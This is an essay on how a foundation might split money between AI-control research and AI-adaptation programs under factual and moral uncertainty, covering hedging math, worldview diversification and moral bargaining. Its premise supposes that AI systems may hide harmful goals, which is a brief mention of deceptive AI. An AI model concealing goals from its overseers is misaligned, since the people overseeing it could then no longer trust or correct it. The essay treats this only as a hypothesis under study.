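Nobody knows how much experiments could reduce disagreement over AI risk, but a simple model shows why a funder might keep hedging even after an experiment succeeds completely. Nora runs a foundation that must divide its budget between two programs. Program X studies how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and program Y helps today's institutions adapt to AI. Nora thinks X is the right program if AI systems trained by present methods tend to hide harmful goals and future generations matter enough to put X ahead of Y. If either condition fails, she thinks Y is right. Only money spent on the right program does any good.

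Nora gives the empirical claim about hidden goals a 50% chance of being true, and a decisive experiment could test it. She gives a weight of 60% to the judgment about future generations, which no experiment can test. If the claim and the judgment are independent, the weight on X being right is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, which leaves 70% for Y.

Suppose that each doubling of a program's money adds the same amount of good, so returns are logarithmic. If s is the share of the budget that goes to X, the expected value is

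0.3 × log(s) + 0.7 × log(1 − s).

Putting everything into the right program would score log(1), which is zero. Every other split scores less, and the shortfall is the expected loss from not knowing which program is right. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for an even split and 0.76 if X gets a tenth of the money. Raising X's share, s, gains value at the rate 0.3/s and loses it at the rate 0.7/(1 − s). These rates are equal when s is 0.3, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611, so the best share for X equals its weight, 30%.

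If the experiment shows that the claim is false, X cannot be right, so Nora gives everything to Y and the loss is zero. If the claim is true, only the judgment about future generations remains in doubt, and the weight on X and its best share both rise to 60%.

| | Before the experiment | Claim true | Claim false | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best share for X | 30% | 60% | 0% | |
| Expected loss | 0.611 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.336 |

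The experiment removes about 45% of the loss on average, but Nora can stop hedging only if the claim proves false. If it proves true, she will have learned something important but will have more reason to hedge than before. The loss will be slightly larger because her weights will have moved from 30% and 70% to 60% and 40%, which is closer to even.

The mathematics comes from gambling. Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) showed that a gambler who receives tips about fair bets can make money grow at a rate equal to the information in the tips. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) and *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) derive the general rule that the best bets match the probabilities after each tip, and that the average gain is the "mutual information", a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Kelly's gambler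 needs logarithms because winnings multiply from one bet to the next. Grants seldom multiply this way, so Nora needs a different reason to use logarithms.

### What a weight on a value judgment means

Nora's 50% is an ordinary probability, and the experiment will show whether the claim is true. The 60% is harder to interpret. Philosophers who think moral claims can be true or false treat it as a credence, the probability a person gives to a moral view being correct. On that reading, Nora may still fund the wrong program after the experiment and never find out.

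Someone who doubts that moral facts exist can treat the 60% as a share of influence. In his 2016 essay on worldview diversification for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky suggested that choosing between values may amount to choosing which kinds of people one sympathizes with most. Nora would then have no moral fact to discover, and the 0.673 left after a positive result would measure the loss to the two sets of values from sharing a budget.

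Nora cannot check the number under either reading, but a moderate error does little harm. If she used 60% after a positive result but would have settled on 40% after more thought, the extra loss would be 0.08, equivalent to wasting about 8% of the budget.

The arithmetic would be the same if the 60% were Nora's probability for a factual claim that nobody can test before the money is due, such as that institutions will adapt to AI in time. But some arguments for hedging apply only to values.

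### When all the money should go to one program

If every dollar did the same amount of good, the expected value would be 0.3s + 0.7(1 − s), which is highest when X gets nothing. After a positive result it would be 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), which is highest when X gets everything. Nora would move all her money from one program to the other and not hedge at either point, even though the judgment about future generations would be as unsettled as before.

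Logarithms are extreme in the opposite direction. They make the loss infinite if Nora gives nothing to a program with any weight at all, so they guarantee some hedging. Between these extremes, suppose that the good a program does grows as its money raised to the power a. The best ratio of X's money to Y's is then

(weight on X / weight on Y)^(1/(1 − a)).

| How good grows with money | Share for X before | Share for X if the claim is true |
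|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 30% | 60% |
| Ten times the money does twice as much good | 23% | 64% |
| Ten times the money does 3.2 times as much | 16% | 69% |
| Ten times the money does eight times as much | 0.02% | 98% |
| Ten times the money does ten times as much | 0% | 100% |

So a hedge of a useful size makes sense only if returns diminish substantially. Otherwise, even a permanent disagreement gives Nora no reason to split the money, at least if she can measure the good both programs do on one scale.

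Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give an example in which two theories measure good on a common scale. Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d percent of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected good is 260 + 0.8d. Giving everything to deworming yields 340, while splitting the money 60–40 yields 308.

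Disagreement may also fail to lead to hedging because each side is certain of being right. Suppose Ruth and Priya, who disagree about how much unborn people count, are both certain and each run a foundation. Each foundation would back a single program, and neither would be making a mistake by its own standards. Nora would hedge only if Nora were unsure which view is right. Other people's dissent can create that uncertainty. Karnofsky gave as one reason for uncertainty that intelligent, reasonable people know the arguments for each worldview and still reject it. But a funder who thinks the dissenters have made an error needn't give their views any weight.

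Conversely, an uncertain funder may have good reason not to split the money, because the total across donors can be well hedged even if no single donor hedges. Suppose other donors already spend $90 million on Y and nothing on X, and Nora has $10 million. If returns depend on each program's total funding, Nora would like X to have $30 million of the $100 million, so all $10 million should go to X.

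### Diminishing returns and fairness

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky gave two main reasons for spreading money across causes, the first of which was diminishing returns. For causes such as farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI, he guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities, and that beyond this point ten times the money would do only about twice as much good.

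Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if it goes to the best one and 1 unit if it goes to any other. Spreading the budget evenly does 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best worldview does only 10 because returns diminish. Karnofsky then imagined that the estimates contain mistakes, so that a tenth of the budget would really do 1,000 units of good if it went to one unidentified worldview and none if it went to another. An even spread is certain to fund the valuable one and does about 1,011 units. Giving everything to the apparent favorite does about 208 on average.

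Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument has limits. If the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, funding only that one does better than splitting the money evenly, although a very uneven split may do better still. Returns also hardly diminish for some causes, such as giving cash to poor people. The guess about how fast they diminish for AI is now ten years old. Even where evidence can't settle the choice between worldviews, a funder can check this guess by comparing the last grants it made with the best ones it turned down.

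The other defense is about fairness. If people with different values had to decide together how to use money before they knew which of them would have it, they might agree that anyone who ended up with far more than the others would spend some of it on everyone's most important causes. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets together and agree to share the winnings.

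Karnofsky estimated that keeping the agreement would leave the rich person 50% worse off, by that person's own values, and the others far better off. With ten people and the same diminishing returns, the rich person would do 2 units of good by spending everything on one cause. Each person has a one in ten chance of becoming rich, so without an agreement each expects 0.2 units of what they value. If they agree to split the money evenly, each is sure of 1 unit.

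But this argument also depends on diminishing returns. If returns were constant, the winner could do 10 units of good, and each person would expect 1 unit with or without the agreement. They might still prefer to share because they dislike risk, or because they think it unfair for everything to go to one person's values, but sharing would not increase the good anyone expected.

In its current statement, Coefficient Giving puts more emphasis on the lack of a common scale. It describes four worldviews, centered on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. It says that more information cannot settle disputes between them over values, and that they often have no shared unit, not even the value of saving a life today. It therefore allocates money largely by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this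 will not maximize good by any single standard.

A small example shows why the unit matters. Suppose Nora thinks it equally likely that a future life counts as much as a present one and that it counts 1/100 as much. If a present life is the unit, a future life is worth 0.505 on average. If a future life is the unit, a present life is worth either 1 or 100, which averages 50.5, so a future life is worth only about 0.02 of a present one. A program that saves ten future lives is therefore better than one that saves a single present life by the first method, but worse by the second. Nora's credences are the same in both cases, and no fact about the programs shows which unit to use.

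Coefficient Giving's view that some values are incomparable is controversial, as it acknowledges. Some philosophers think all moral theories can be compared on a common scale. If they are right and returns are constant, a worldview given even a small weight can determine where all the funding goes. Karnofsky noted that if a program looks 10,000 times better than the alternatives under one worldview, a 1% to 10% chance that the worldview is right could justify concentrating on that program.

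For AI risk, the two defenses apply to different disputes. Ruth and Priya disagree about values, so either defense might persuade a funder torn between their views. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps disagree mainly about cause and effect. They could count deaths and disasters in the same units, so a funder can't cite the lack of a common scale as a reason to divide money between them, however long their dispute lasts. Diminishing returns are still a reason to divide it, and a dislike of risk or of unknown odds can be another. Coefficient Giving's four worldviews are much broader than this dispute, so a funder could follow them and still spend the entire share for catastrophic risks on one theory of how AI goes wrong.

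### The limits of compromise between two people

A foundation whose directors disagree might try to combine their opinions into one set of probabilities and one set of values instead of dividing its budget. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish studied this problem in 1989 for two people who each maximize expected value but differ in both their probabilities and their values. They required the compromise to maximize expected value too, and to prefer one option to another whenever both people do. They proved that, under mild conditions, the only way to meet both requirements is to adopt one person's probabilities and values in full.

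Suppose the directors, Ana and Ben, could fund an institute that will work on controlling AI if it proves dangerous and on using AI in medicine if it proves safe. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is dangerous, and she values only the control work, at 10. Ben thinks the chance is 10%, and he values only the medical work, also at 10. Each therefore values the institute at 9. They could instead fund audits, which each values at 6, so both prefer the institute.

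Averaging the directors' opinions gives a 50% chance of danger and makes each kind of work worth 5, so the institute is worth 5 too. The audits are still worth 6, so the foundation would fund them even though both directors prefer the institute. With a compromise closer to Ana's opinions, the foundation would choose the institute, but the theorem implies that it would then overrule both directors on some other choice.

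The 1989 proof assumed that an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a sequel by the same three researchers, drops this assumption and finds that compromise is still possible only under very restrictive conditions.

The difficulty disappears if the directors agree about either the facts or the values. If Ana and Ben had the same probabilities, averaging their values would never lead to a choice they both opposed. The same would be true of averaging their probabilities if they had the same values. Experiments can therefore help a divided board even when they don't change its members' values. Partial agreement helps too. If Ana gave danger 55% and Ben gave it 45%, each would value the institute at 5.5 and the averaged opinion would still value it at 5, so the mismatch would be half a unit instead of four.

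A foundation might also reject the theorem's requirement. Ana and Ben favor the institute for opposite reasons, and one of them will be disappointed. When people agree on an option only because they disagree about the facts, their agreement is weaker evidence that the option is good. A board could defend choosing the audits on those grounds.

### Splitting by credence or bargaining

Giving each director a separate budget avoids having to merge their opinions. A single funder with conflicting moral views can likewise give each view its own budget. The simplest rule is to divide the money by credence, so a view held with 60% credence gets 60% of it. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this rule attractive but show that it can waste the entire budget.

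In their example, Jane is torn equally between a theory on which creating new people is good and one on which it is bad. If she split her budget evenly between the theories, she would fund a fertility program and a contraception program whose effects cancel out. Suppose spending the whole budget on either program does 10 units of good under one theory and 10 units of harm under the other, while spending it on malaria nets does 3 units of good under both. The even split is then worth zero under each theory, so the nets are better under both. A funder who paid one group to campaign for a pause in AI development and another to campaign against it would make a similar mistake. Independent audits, which both the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps support, might be better on both views.

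Kaczmarek and colleagues propose imagining a representative for each theory who controls a share of the money equal to the funder's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares separately or make a deal that both prefer. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among the possible deals with a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of gains. A deal that gives each side 4 units has a product of 16, so it beats one that gives them 2 and 6, with a product of 12. Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, which leaves the choice of deal unchanged. The rule therefore needs no common scale, and a theory cannot take over the budget merely because it implies enormous stakes.

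Bargaining also leads back to Nora's logarithms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version of Nash's rule that gives more influence to theories with higher credence. It chooses the option with the highest value of

sum over theories of credence × log(gain over the outcome if bargaining fails).

Suppose failure would give each theory its worst outcome, and each theory's gain is proportional to the money its program receives. If the credences are 60% and 40%, the rule splits the money 60–40. This is the clearest case in which a disagreement about values justifies hedging without diminishing returns.

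Each theory still handles factual uncertainty by expected value, so Nora would treat the two kinds of doubt differently. Suppose returns are constant and the claim about hidden goals has a 51% chance of being true. The representative for future generations controls 60% of the budget and puts it all into X, because X is slightly more likely than Y to be right on that theory. At 49%, all that money would go to Y. The earlier model multiplied the two doubts together and gave X about 30% in either case.

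The distinction has some support. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd cites research on savers who tend to divide their money evenly among whatever funds they are offered. People offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while people offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put that share into stocks. Lloyd considers this a bias but thinks the case for splitting under moral uncertainty survives reflection. Others may not share that intuition.

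Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of maximizing expected value, for several reasons. With constant returns, their bargaining rule rates a 60–40 split of the money the same as a weighted coin flip for all of it. Most people who want to split a budget would not be equally happy with the coin flip. The result also depends on what would happen if the imaginary representatives failed to agree, which is unclear. Kaczmarek and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that each representative would spend its own share.

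Another problem is that the outcome depends on which choices the representatives consider together, and no funder can put every future decision into one negotiation. In Nora's case with a 51% chance, the representative for future generations cares little whether X or Y gets the money, while the other cares a lot. If they bargained over this grant alone, X would still get 60%. If they also had to decide on a grant that mattered much more to future generations, each could give way where it cared less, and both would do better.

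Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a fixed annual split prevents such deals. Suppose X and Y each get the same amount every year. This year, another million dollars would do 10 units of good in X, while the last million in Y does 2. Next year the figures are reversed. Moving a million from Y to X this year and a million back next year would gain each program 8 units, so a funder who keeps the split fixed passes up an improvement by the standards of both worldviews.

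Sempere shows that the same funder must be making inconsistent comparisons. In one illustration, the funder's choices in one year imply that a unit of good in one cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in another. If the opportunities then change but the budgets stay the same, the next year's choices can imply a range that contradicts the first.

Sempere suggests letting worldviews trade money, or estimating the value of progress in each cause and moving money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. Trading works without a common scale, but its terms may depend on which side is more stubborn. Estimation requires a common scale, which Coefficient Giving doubts exists, and Sempere concedes that estimates for speculative work on the long-term future are rudimentary. Grantees also need steady income, so a funder might rebalance every few years instead of every few months.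 Sempere adds that Open Philanthropy's scheme was probably more sophisticated than a fixed split. In a 2018 post that Sempere quotes, the organization favored giving up a modest amount of good by one worldview's standards to take an opportunity that was huge and unusual by another's.

### Setting the experiment budget

Nora can use the model to limit spending on experiments. With logarithmic returns, spending a fraction c of the budget on an experiment lowers the value of what remains by −log(1 − c). The decisive experiment reduces the expected loss by 0.274, so it is worth up to 24% of the budget. This limit depends heavily on the judgment the experiment cannot test.

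| Weight on the judgment that favors X | Loss before | Average loss after | Share of loss removed | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.199 | 0.163 | 18% | 3.5% of budget |
| 30% | 0.423 | 0.305 | 28% | 11% |
| 60% | 0.611 | 0.336 | 45% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.688 | 0.163 | 76% | 41% |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

If Nora gives the judgment only 10%, X is probably the wrong program whatever the experiment finds, so the result is worth little. The experiment settles which program is right only if she is certain of the judgment. A funder should therefore estimate how much of the expected loss comes from empirical uncertainty before deciding how much to spend on reducing that uncertainty.

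These are upper limits, so an experiment that costs 1% of the budget should get 1%. They also assume a perfect experiment. Suppose instead that the result is right 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. X's best share then becomes 48% after a positive result and 12% after a negative one. The experiment removes 13% of the loss and is worth at most 8% of the budget. Most of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study were expected to change people's views much less than this experiment would.

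The share of the budget worth spending on the decisive experiment also depends on returns. If returns are constant, the experiment raises the expected value from 70% to 80% of what Nora could achieve with perfect knowledge, so it is worth up to 12.5% of the budget instead of 24%. It still has value because it can change which program gets all the funding.

The limit also depends on when the result arrives. If Nora has already spent half the money by then, the result can improve only the other half, and the limit falls from 24% to about 13% of the total. Nora could postpone some grants, but only if the programs can wait. Several foundations that face the same question can also share the cost of one experiment, since they can all use the result.

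Thinking about values can make an experiment more useful. If Nora first settled the judgment about future generations, the expected gain from the experiment would rise from 0.274 to 0.416. She would then either need the result to choose between X and Y or know that Y was right whatever the result. The empirical share of a disagreement can therefore change, and Nora should estimate it again if the weights change.

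Before the experiment begins, Nora can write down how each result would change the hedge. In this model, a positive result would raise X's share from 30% to 60%, and a negative one would end its funding. Nora also needs to be able to act on either result. Coefficient Giving values working across several worldviews partly because this lets it move money quickly when its beliefs change. If X had no staff or capable grantees, Nora could not double its funding at short notice, and if its grants ran for ten years, she could not end them. Grants that come up for renewal soon after the result is due would let her do either.
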